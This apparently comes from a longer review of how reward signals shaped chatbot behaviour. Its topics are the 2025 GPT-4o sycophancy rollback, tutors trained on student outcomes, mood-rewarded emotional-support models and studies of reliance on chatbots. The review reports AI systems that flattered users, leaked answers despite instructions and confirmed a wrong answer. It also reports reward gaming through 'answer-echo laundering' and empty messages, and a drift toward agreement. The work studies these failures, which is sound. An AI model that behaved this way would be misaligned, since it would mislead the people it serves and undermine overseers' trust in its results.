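In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

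The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included more recent training data and changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

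OpenAI had evidence against releasing the update but gave it too little weight. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had no sycophancy score to weigh against the users' approval, and it released the update. The user trial couldn't have settled the matter because, like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the replies.

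OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but less with a companion that people come back to because they have become dependent on it. Such a companion would score well on Chai's 30-day retention rate, which is also a long-term measure.

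The case only partly resembles Williams and colleagues' experiments, though it is sometimes read as a real-world confirmation of them. Their models learned only from users' approval, whereas GPT-4o also had several other rewards, for things such as correctness and safety. The update's flattery was also widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within two days, rather than aimed at 2% of users. The closest match is with the experiment on political questions, where the model agreed with everyone.

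OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It reports no comparison between versions of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so there is no way to tell how much of the sycophancy came from that reward rather than the other changes. It also doesn't say what the primary signal measured or how much weight the thumbs reward had. A model would need memory to treat susceptible people differently. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there is no evidence of a broad effect. It doesn't say who was affected.

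## Tutors rewarded for what students can solve afterwards, 2025–2026

Training a tutor on results requires a measure of learning, and students' success while the tutor is helping can be a very poor one. A chatbot that gives students the answers to their exercises will probably get good ratings, and the students will get good marks, but neither is evidence that they could do the exercises alone.

### Practice marks and exam marks

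Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared the two in maths lessons with nearly a thousand high-school students. The students were in grades 9 to 11 in Turkey, according to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the sessions. Students first worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook, and then took an exam with no help at all. The researchers randomly assigned the help available during practice:

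- **GPT Base** was a plain chat window for GPT-4, much like ChatGPT.
- **GPT Tutor** was GPT-4 with instructions, written with input from teachers, to give hints instead of answers.
- The control group had no AI.

Practice marks were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, which had never had AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students who had practised with GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group.

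Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a crutch. The GPT Tutor result matters just as much for reward design. Students using GPT Tutor had by far the best practice marks, and their tutor had instructions not to give answers away, yet they learned no more than students with a textbook. A reward based on practice marks would have favoured both chatbots over no chatbot, even though neither improved exam results.

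Chen, Mackey and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with 148 students. Access to a chatbot and an automatic proof reviewer significantly improved their homework but had no significant effect on their exams. However, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies in which ChatGPT improved learning on average, though the results varied a lot.

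### Rewarding the next correct answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a tutor on a prediction of whether the student's next answer would be correct. They took maths dialogues and collected several possible versions of the tutor's next message, from the original human tutor, GPT-4o and two smaller models. Each version received this score:

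score = w × predicted chance of a correct answer + (1 − w) × rubric score

The prediction came from a language model trained to estimate what a student knows from the dialogue so far. GPT-4o produced the rubric score by checking whether the message was accurate, identified the student's mistake, gave a useful hint, held back the final answer and was encouraging. The weight w was normally 0.5. When one version scored more than 0.1 higher than another, the two became a training pair for DPO, which trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the higher-scoring one. This score depends on what the student can do next, but it covers a single message, so it isn't an outcome reward for a conversation.

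In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract what she paid. GPT-4o worked out the profit on a half dozen and asked for the total profit. The student model estimated a 59% chance that the student would then get it right. The trained tutor asked only, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?", and the estimate was 84%. Both messages got 10 out of 10 on the rubric, so the trained tutor's message would score 0.125 higher under the formula, enough to form a training pair.

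Over the whole test set, the average predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% for the trained tutor and 49% for GPT-4o, while their rubric scores were nearly equal. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor achieved the higher figure mainly by setting more concrete and manageable tasks. This can be good teaching for a student who is stuck, but a student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding profit. The predicted chance rises whether the tutor has improved the student's understanding or made the question easier.

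Two university students also ranked the messages by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, and on average they put the trained tutor's first. But their rankings hardly agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement) or with the student model's (0.08), so the model's predictions have little human support. Scarlatos and colleagues lacked access to enough real students, which they call their most significant limitation.

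### Rewarding a solved problem

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues put the test at the end of the conversation. Their tutor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The simulated student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could solve about a quarter of the problems by itself. The two exchanged up to 16 messages about a problem, and then the tutor received this reward:

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

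- r_sol is the solve rate. After the dialogue the student writes eight separate solutions, and r_sol is the share with the right answer.
- r_ped is 1 if every judge accepts the dialogue and 0 if any judge rejects it. An LLM judge assesses each dialogue four times, twice for answer leakage and twice for whether the tutor keeps its messages short and natural and lets the student do most of the talking.
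- λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty for a rejected dialogue.

There were also small rewards and penalties for format and length. The method needed no human annotation, and a training run cost about $400.

Suppose a tutor asks good questions, the student then gets five of the eight solutions right, and every judge accepts. The reward is 0.625 + (1 − 1) × λ = 0.625, whatever λ is. In another dialogue about the same problem, the tutor writes out the solution, the student gets all eight right, and a judge rejects. The reward is 1 + (0 − 1) × λ = 1 − λ. Giving away the solution therefore earns more than asking questions when λ = 0 (1 versus 0.625), but less when λ = 1.5 (−0.5 versus 0.625). The two dialogues earn the same reward when λ = 0.375.

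More generally, suppose good questions would bring the solve rate to s and giving the answer would bring it to 1. Leaking the answer then raises the tutor's reward whenever s is below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, this is still the case for any problem where honest teaching would leave the student below 50%. Once λ reaches 1, a leak that the judges notice never raises the reward.

The table gives results on 500 new problems. The rise is the student's solve rate after the dialogue minus its solve rate alone.

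| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

A penalty of λ = 0.5 kept most of the rise and brought leakage slightly below its level before training. Larger penalties generally reduced both leakage and the rise, but unevenly. The tutor with λ = 1.25 did better than the one with λ = 1 on both measures, probably because of chance differences between training runs. Leakage also continued at values of λ where a leak can't increase the tutor's reward if the training judge notices it. The judge presumably missed some leaks that were caught by the different model that counted them for the table.

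Leaking the answer raises the tutor's reward because the student attempts the same problem again with the whole conversation in view and can copy the answer. The simulated student's parameters never change, so the conversation text is all it can take from the lesson. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure would be to test later whether students can apply what they learned to other problems.

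This incentive overrode a direct instruction. Every tutor in the table, including the one trained with λ = 0, had a prompt forbidding it to reveal the answer. In one printed dialogue, the λ = 0 tutor greets the student, works through every case of an equation and boxes the final answer, all in its first message.

The two sets of judging instructions also don't cover whether the tutor's maths is right, so only the solve rate could count against a mathematical mistake. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print a dialogue containing such a mistake, from the λ = 0.75 tutor, as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone pressed the square-root key instead of the square key and got 9. They must have entered 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor leads the student to 81, confirms it as correct, and congratulates the student on working it out alone.

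### Testing a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test instead of adjusting λ. Macina and Sachan had also worked on the earlier tutor. The dilemma in the title is that a student with too little help gets stuck, while a student with too much help learns nothing because the tutor has done the work. Their test has four steps:

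1. Before the lesson, the simulated student attempts a variant of the problem 16 times. If the lesson is about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, for example, the variant might ask about 34,034.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem.
3. A program replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)".
4. The student attempts the variant another 16 times, with only its own messages from the lesson to refer to.

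The result is a normalized gain, which measures improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) ÷ (1 − solve rate before)

A rise in the solve rate from 25% to 62.5% and a rise from 75% to 87.5% both count as a gain of 0.5, because each covers half the remaining distance to 100%. Without this adjustment, the tutor's reward would be three times as large for the first lesson as for the second. If the solve rate falls, the gain is the unadjusted difference.

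The gain then counts only if an LLM judge finds that everything the tutor taught was correct and that the tutor didn't hand over the solution. A dialogue that fails either check gets −0.2, however well the student does on the variant. Naming the key method before the student has attempted anything counts as handing over the solution, even if the tutor phrases it as a question. Confirming a wrong answer fails the correctness check, so the calculator dialogue would now get −0.2. Tutors that pass both checks lose part of any positive gain if their messages or private reasoning are too long.

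Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had already tried something like a gate by replacing the whole reward with a fixed penalty whenever a judge rejected the dialogue. With a penalty of 1, leakage fell to 5.3%, but the solve rate rose by only 12.6 points. Their test still rewarded telling, which the judges penalized. Macina and colleagues hoped that hiding the tutor's words would end this conflict.

A 4-billion-parameter tutor was trained with the full method and then with one part missing, to find out what each part contributed. The last column shows how often an automatic scoring model scored the tutor's next message higher than a human teacher's.

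| Version | Gain on the variant | Solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over solutions twice as often, but the simulated gain was almost unchanged. The new test no longer rewarded the tutor for telling, but it didn't discourage telling either. Macina and colleagues explain that the simulated student gained about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it. A copied method remains in the student's messages when the test begins, and it can be enough to solve a problem of the same type.

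In the last row, 27% of the tutor's messages were empty because it had used up its word limit on private reasoning. Empty messages can't leak anything, so the 13% is not clear evidence that leaving the tutor's words visible worked. Macina and colleagues also trained each version only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be chance.

The full method had mixed results across model sizes. Training reduced the share of dialogues in which a 14-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution from 98% to 32%. For the largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, that share stayed at 9%, while its gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29. After training, the 4-billion and 9-billion tutors still gave away the solution in 31% and 25% of dialogues, about four times the rate of the best commercial models.

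Macina and colleagues also tested the earlier group's released tutor and found that it gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues. Their standard for leakage was stricter than the earlier paper's, so this result doesn't refute the low rates reported there. The untrained model behind the tutor leaked the solution in 29.3% of dialogues by the earlier standard and 93% by the stricter one. Training therefore reduced leakage only modestly by the stricter standard, from 93% to 83%.

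These two models achieved gains of 0.13 and 0.14 despite handing over nearly everything. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts during the lesson, and that simulated gain is a weak way to rank tutors. They instead base their claims about teaching quality on outside benchmarks in which other language models grade the tutors.

### New shortcuts and lost habits

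Hiding the tutor's messages created a new way to cheat. During development, some tutors gave the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so that it appeared in the student's messages, which the program doesn't hide. Macina and colleagues call this "answer-echo laundering". Other tutors sent messages with no content and were rewarded for the gain that the student would have made unaided. The correctness gate now also rejects dialogues in which the tutor dictates what the student should say or never tries to teach. The researchers read conversations and used a separate judge to watch for such behaviour, but they don't report how often it still occurred.

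The surviving strategy looks more like teaching. Macina and colleagues sorted the 27-billion-parameter tutor's messages into 13 types, using the same plain prompt before and after training. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% of messages to 41.4%, and requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. The gates penalize many explanations, so that drop is expected, but they don't require the tutor to ask for justifications.

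Macina and colleagues interpret the justification requests as something the tutor learned to make because they helped the student. Such requests plausibly help, since the test depends on what the student has written. But the training prompt already stated that students remember best what they "put into their own words", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from that of practising with this prompt.

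During training, the tutor stopped asking students to work independently altogether. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help so that students learn to manage alone, but the benefit appears over several problems, and each training episode ended after one. Encouragement remained rare, at about 2% of moves, because it didn't affect how well the simulated student did maths. Macina and colleagues add that a tutor trained against one simulated student may adapt to that student's mistakes. *StudentSim* (2026) describes an attempt to train a better simulator and use it as the reward for a chess tutor.

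### Trials with real students

Scarlatos and colleagues, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, and Macina and colleagues report no trials of their tutors with real students. Related systems have had classroom trials, but it is important to know what training those systems had.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) tested LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15 who were using Eedi, an online maths platform, at five British schools. When students got the first question in a unit wrong, some received a pre-written hint and others chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose a human tutor or LearnLM. Human tutors read every message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the student saw it.

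| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | Any follow-up question right | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The results here also depend heavily on the choice of test. Students with a human tutor were about 26 percentage points ahead of those with a hint on a second try at the same question, but only 4.5 points ahead on the next topic. Students tutored by LearnLM and by humans did almost equally well on the original question but differed by 5.5 points on the next topic.

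That gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better than the human tutors at 93.6%. The advantage over hints is much more certain. The next topic was part of the same short course, so the result doesn't show what students remembered weeks later.

The human supervision also matters. Human tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. When they later reviewed the drafts they had edited or rewritten, they found only five factual errors. The most common reason for editing, behind 44.3% of the edits, was to change the pace before the student became frustrated. LearnLM kept asking for explanations from students who had the answer and wanted to move on. An AI tutor trained on a simulated student's solve rate could easily pick up the same habit, because there is no penalty for asking too much when the simulated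 student never loses patience.

Google had fine-tuned LearnLM for teaching and, for this trial, instructed it to ask questions that would help students find their own mistakes. It didn't train the model on the trial's results. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say LearnLM was trained on a mixture of synthetic and human-collected data, along with preference annotations, which record people's opinions of replies. In their simulation, one version of LearnLM leaked the solution in 0.9% of dialogues but raised the solve rate by 4.3 points, less than the small untrained model did. LearnLM would have ranked very low under a reward based on that simulated student. The comparison with the classroom trial is loose, because the classroom version had human supervisors and may have been a different model, but it gives another reason to doubt rankings based on simulated gain.

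Chung and colleagues did use reinforcement learning with real students, but to choose exercises rather than what the tutor says. Two of them, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, had also led the Turkish experiment. In the new trial, students at ten Taipei high schools took a five-month Python course. Half worked through a fixed sequence of exercises from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose each exercise's difficulty from four levels.

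The algorithm estimates how much the student knows, how fast they learn and how far they could get. After every exercise, it updates these estimates using a language model's assessment of the student's attempts and chats, where repeatedly asking for the answer counts differently from asking how two commands differ. It then simulates many possible sequences of exercises, chooses the one with the highest predicted final performance, and assigns its first exercise. The predictions come from a model of learning that the researchers had calibrated in a pilot study.

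At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person without AI. Those with personalized sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Chung and colleagues say that some estimates equate this with six to nine months of schooling, though it would move an average student only from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or weren't comparable for other reasons. The researchers found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. Their analysis suggests that personalized sequences helped mainly by keeping students more engaged.

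This is the better evidence that optimizing for learning can help real students, because they took the final exam without help after months of work. But both groups used the same chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until the student had made a substantial effort and was not trained on learning gains. To test the effect of a tutor's dialogue, researchers would have to keep the exercises the same and vary the chatbot, as Bastani and colleagues did in Turkey with two differently prompted versions of GPT-4.

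## Emotional support rewarded by a simulated person's mood, 2025–2026

A program can check a maths answer against a key, but emotional support has no such key. Hong and colleagues had combined ESConv's distress ratings with GPT-3.5's guesses about invented conversations. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used no human ratings and took its reward entirely from a language model that plays a troubled person and keeps a running score of that person's mood.

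### How the simulated person works

Wang and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, took their simulator from an existing test of chatbots called SAGE. It works as follows:

1. **Persona.** A language model receives three random lines of everyday conversation and a personality trait. From these it writes a character with a name, age, job, hobbies and manner of speaking.
2. **Background and hidden wish.** The language model then writes a story about what is troubling the character, including what they have already tried. Each story is built around one of eight wishes, such as wanting advice or wanting someone to listen. It also describes which replies would raise or lower the character's mood. The character may hint at the wish but not state it.
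3. **Mood update.** After each reply from the policy, the simulator analyses what the reply was meant to express, whether it fits the wish and how the character feels about it. It then chooses a change between −10 and +10, which is added to a mood score that runs from 0 to 100.
4. **Answer.** The simulator writes the character's next message to suit the new mood. A character who reaches 100 says thank you and goodbye, and one whose mood gets very low walks out.

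The reward for the whole conversation is the final mood score divided by 100. Suppose a woman whose mood is 45 describes a quarrel with her sister, and her hidden wish is to be listened to. The policy lists five ways to apologize, and her mood drops by 6. It then asks what hurt her most, and her mood rises by 8, then by another 25 over the next few replies. She finishes at 72, so the reward is 0.72.

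Unlike ESConv's ratings, which measured distress, the mood score combines emotion and participation. The simulator's instructions say it represents whether the character "enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue". A woman who is still miserable about her sister but likes the conversation could therefore have a high score.

### Scores before and after training

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 scenarios in which another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the simulated person. They compared GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network to predict the reward. They ran each method with and without an instruction to plan every reply privately before writing it. The "thinking" models, which were given this instruction, got no reward when they left out the plan.

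The table gives results on 100 new scenarios with the same kind of simulated person. A conversation counts as a success if the mood reaches 100 and as a failure if it ends below 10.

| Model | Average final mood | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO, no private plan | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO, private plan | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, no private plan | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
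| GRPO, private plan | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 82.4 | 55% | 4% |

All four trained models did far better than the original, and the best came close to Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best model's score on a set of maths problems fell only from 77.8 to 76.6, and its coding score rose slightly.

Planning helped with both PPO and GRPO. Wang and colleagues say that models without it tended to settle on safe phrases that suit almost any problem, such as "I'm here for you". It is less clear which method is better. PPO with planning scored highest of the four trained models in the table, but GRPO with planning scored highest on a sample of 30 scenarios that the researchers followed during training. The paper also gives two different final scores for that GRPO model, 72.0 and 77.7. Without repeated training runs, a difference of this size is weak evidence for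 either method.

### What "verifiable" means here

The V in RLVER stands for "verifiable", which researchers normally use for rewards based on something a program can check, such as the answer to an equation. Wang and colleagues apply the term to the mood score because each change follows from written reasoning about the character's persona, situation and wish. They call the score deterministic and contrast it with a reward network, which produces a number without an explanation.

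The simulator's mood changes are a language model's judgments about a fictional character, so there is no independent fact to compare them with. Readers can see the simulator's reasons and check its addition, but they can't show that a reply scored +7 should have been scored +3.

Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the score correlates strongly with a psychological questionnaire on relationships and with ratings of empathy, which suggests that it captures something about good conversation. They also checked whether the model had just learned to write longer replies, and found that it hadn't. That rules out one kind of reward hacking, but the model could still have learned to flatter without writing longer replies.

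One way to test the score is to change the model that computes it. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, which describes empathetic dialogue as "inherently non-verifiable", Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) retested an RLVER model with three newer language models as judges. They also used EQBench3, a separate test of emotional intelligence based on role-play and transcript analysis.

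| Judge | Mood test, before training | Mood test, after | EQBench3, before | EQBench3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 32.1 | 32.0 |

The improvement on the mood test is large with every judge, so the model didn't just learn the quirks of DeepSeek-V3. But the score itself depends a lot on the judge. With GPT-5.5 as judge, none of the trained model's conversations reached 100. The model barely improved on EQBench3. The training evidently taught it to do well in conversations with this type of simulated person, but there is little evidence that it became more empathetic in general.

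### When agreement raises the score

A character's hidden wish largely determines which replies the reward favours. These are the wishes in the 500 training scenarios:

| What the simulated person wants | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 |
| Guidance towards self-reflection and personal growth | 66 |
| A critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Deep empathy, not just comfort | 64 |
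| Someone to listen to their feelings | 63 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that helps them overcome the difficulty | 58 |
| Sincere praise for what they did | 57 |

In 123 scenarios, or about a quarter, the person wants to hear that they were blameless or did well. The simulator checks whether a reply fits that wish but not whether it is true. For example, a man who missed his daughter's school play might blame his wife for not reminding him and want to hear that it wasn't his fault. "You couldn't have known" would raise his mood, and "Could you have put it in your calendar?" would lower it, even though the question might do his family more good.

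The same question could raise the score in the 132 scenarios where the person wants self-reflection or critical analysis, because the reward favours giving people what they came for, which is not always agreement. This is a reasonable aim for a friend in many situations, but it leaves the choice between comfort and candour to the person who is upset. The therapy-talk experiment by Williams and colleagues showed how badly that can go when people want encouragement for something harmful.

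The policy also has to infer whether the man wants to be excused or challenged. If it can't, its best reply is the one with the higher average score over both kinds of person. Suppose reassurance changes the mood by +8 for someone who wants to be excused and by −2 for someone who wants to be challenged, while a probing question changes it by −8 and +8 respectively. With equal numbers of each, reassurance averages +3 and the question averages 0, so training would favour reassurance.

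Something like this seems to have happened. According to DeepSeek-V3's labels of the strategies in the policy's replies, praise and deep empathy became much more common during training, while advice and problem analysis remained rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. But in exactly half of the scenarios, the simulated person wants analysis, self-reflection or advice. A likely explanation, given in the paper's appendix, is that the simulated person may respond well to general encouragement even when it doesn't address their goal.

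Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulator that responds well only when a reply addresses the hidden wish. It reacted positively to 33.1% of a set of sample replies, compared with 52.4% for the standard one. Models trained with the strict simulator did worse, even though it should have discouraged empty encouragement. With PPO and planning, the average mood on the standard test was 66.4 after strict training and 79.2 after standard training. Even when tested with the strict simulator, the model trained on it scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the other. The researchers suggest that a weak model rarely gets a positive reaction from a strict simulator, so it receives too little feedback to improve.

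### Rewarding values that people express

A few months before RLVER, Kim, Mok and colleagues at Seoul National University (2025) argued in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* that mood was the wrong target. In their example, a program that measures positive sentiment gives a help-seeker's polite "Thank you" a score of 0.758. It gives only 0.583 to a message in which someone accepts that change won't be easy but commits to it, though the second message is the better sign that the conversation helped.

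They propose rewarding the supporter when the help-seeker expresses personal values, such as self-direction or benevolence. One trained model predicts which values to encourage at each point, and another suggests a reply that might bring them out. Both learned from more than 20,000 examples taken from a Reddit forum where people describe their troubles. The supporter itself is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each of its replies gets this score:

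score = N₁ + γN₂ + γ²N₃ + …

N₁ is the number of times the targeted values appear in the help-seeker's next message, N₂ is the number in the message after that, and so on for a fixed number of messages. The discount factor γ makes later messages count less. If γ is 0.8 and the values appear twice in the next message and once in the following one, the score is 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. Kim and colleagues compared two possible replies at each turn and used DPO to train the supporter to prefer the higher-scoring one.

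The case for values rests partly on the ESConv conversations. Among help-seekers who began at the highest level of distress, those who finished at 1 or 2 expressed an average of 7.9 positive values in their last four messages, compared with 6.5 for those who finished at 3 or 4. This doesn't establish that talking about values reduces distress, because people who already feel better may find it easier to talk about what matters to them.

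In conversations with simulated help-seekers, the trained supporter was better than most alternatives at drawing out values and competitive at reducing distress. Two clinical psychologists who co-wrote the paper praised it for acknowledging people's difficulties and pointing out positive aspects of their situation. The reward gives the supporter less reason to flatter someone into a good mood. But it still depends on what a simulated person writes during the conversation, and people can say they value independence without acting differently afterward.

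### Criteria that change during the conversation

Huang and colleagues focus on timing. A person who has just lost a job may need comfort at first, then help in making sense of what happened, and only later a plan. Their method, CARE, writes new marking criteria for every turn, in three categories:

- **Affective empathy** recognizes and accepts what the person feels.
- **Cognitive empathy** clarifies how the person understands the situation.
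- **Proactive empathy** strengthens the person's ability to act.

A language model called the rubric generator reads the conversation so far, assigns weights to affective, cognitive and proactive empathy, and writes specific criteria for each category. A second model scores the policy's reply on each criterion. The reward is the weighted average of the three category scores. Early in a conversation, the weights might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A warm reply that scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 would get 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.71. If the person later asks what to do next and the weights become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same scores would give 0.43.

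Huang and colleagues trained the rubric generator on 1,500 example rubrics and 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. The generator usually gave affective empathy the most weight early in a conversation, and cognitive empathy overtook it at around the eighth turn. The weight on proactive empathy remained small.

When CARE is added to RLVER, it replaces the mood score completely. The policy still talks to the simulated person, but its reward now depends on the quality of each reply, not on how that person feels at the end. Strictly speaking, it is therefore no longer an outcome reward.

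Surprisingly, the new model also scored roughly 30 to 45 points higher on mood than the model trained on mood, reaching 91.4, 98.9 and 96.5 with the three judges in the table above. Unlike mood training, its training also clearly raised the EQBench3 scores, to 55.9, 59.6 and 37.7. One plausible reason is that a mark for every turn is more informative than a single mark at the end.

Fifteen annotators with a background in psychology also preferred CARE, choosing its reply as the best of three in 51.5% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the model trained on mood and 23.9% for another recent method. They were judging replies to someone else's conversation, so their choices are weak evidence of how a distressed person would feel. The criteria are also an imperfect guide to human preferences. On 166 new pairs, they matched people's preference 59.4% of the time, contradicted it 29.1% of the time,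 and favoured neither reply in the rest.

Huang and colleagues warn that a reward that adapts to the person can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive. CARE's reward measures neither manipulation nor over-reliance, so they recommend that anyone deploying such a model watch for both.

### Relief, wellbeing and reliance

Someone can feel better after a conversation but be no happier a month later and have come to depend on the chatbot. The mood score measures only the first of these outcomes. A conversation in RLVER lasts eight to ten replies, and the simulation of the person ends with it, so the reward can't reflect whether the advice worked or whether the person stopped calling their friends.

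The training could encourage dependence, because the policy's instructions give it the goal of improving a friend's mood or making "your relationship with them closer". But the simulated person says goodbye once their mood reaches 100, so the policy gains nothing by prolonging a conversation that has already worked. In this respect the reward is safer than Chai's, which favoured replies that kept people writing.

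Reliance isn't always harmful either. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for support. The paper calls it overreliance when it becomes compulsive, excludes other people or weakens the person's own judgment, and treats any resulting harm as a separate question. The study examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from two companion services, Character.AI and Replika. It found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and signs of harm in 10.5%. The behaviours appeared in only 9.8% of the users' messages. The participants were volunteers from companion services, so the percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general. The study also can't show whether the chatbots caused the behaviour.

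### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Experiments are better evidence of cause. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, which was instructed to be more responsive and expressive. They also randomly assigned the topic, which was personal, non-personal or left open.

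Participants' loneliness fell slightly on average, but so did the time they spent socializing. The study had no group without a chatbot, so both changes could have had other causes, such as the season.

The differences between the groups were also small. The regressions appear to be in points on the original scales, where emotional dependence runs from 1 to 5 and loneliness from 1 to 4:

| Comparison | Difference in emotional dependence | Difference in loneliness |
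|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Personal topics, compared with open choice | −0.06 | +0.03 |

The engaging voice did best, though one would expect it to do worst if warmth by itself made people dependent. However, the text version gave empathetic replies most often, in 47% of messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Fang and colleagues think the emotional character of the text conversations may have contributed to dependence. The three versions differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of empathy.

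The comparison with text also adjusts for how long people used the chatbot each day. On average, people chose to use the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes and the text version for 4.4. If longer use increases dependence, this adjustment hides the part of the voice's effect that comes from making people stay longer.

Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent at the end, even after accounting for their answers at the start. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use beyond the five-minute minimum, so it is unclear whether heavy use makes people lonely or people who are becoming lonely use the chatbot more.

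### Attachment without measured dependence

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison group. For five weeks, 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to discuss personal matters, while 60 others used the internet and AI as usual. The researchers balanced the groups for gender, mental health conditions and previous use of AI.

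Feelings of attachment to the AI rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. The difference of 33 percentage points is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2 to 64 points, and attachment was one of 20 measures, so chance could have played a part. The rise in how empathetic people found the AI was much clearer, at 26 points more than in the comparison group.

Dependence, measured by questions on topics such as excessive use and loss of control, did not differ significantly (estimated difference −0.7 points, interval −11.7 to 10.3). The study was small, and a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

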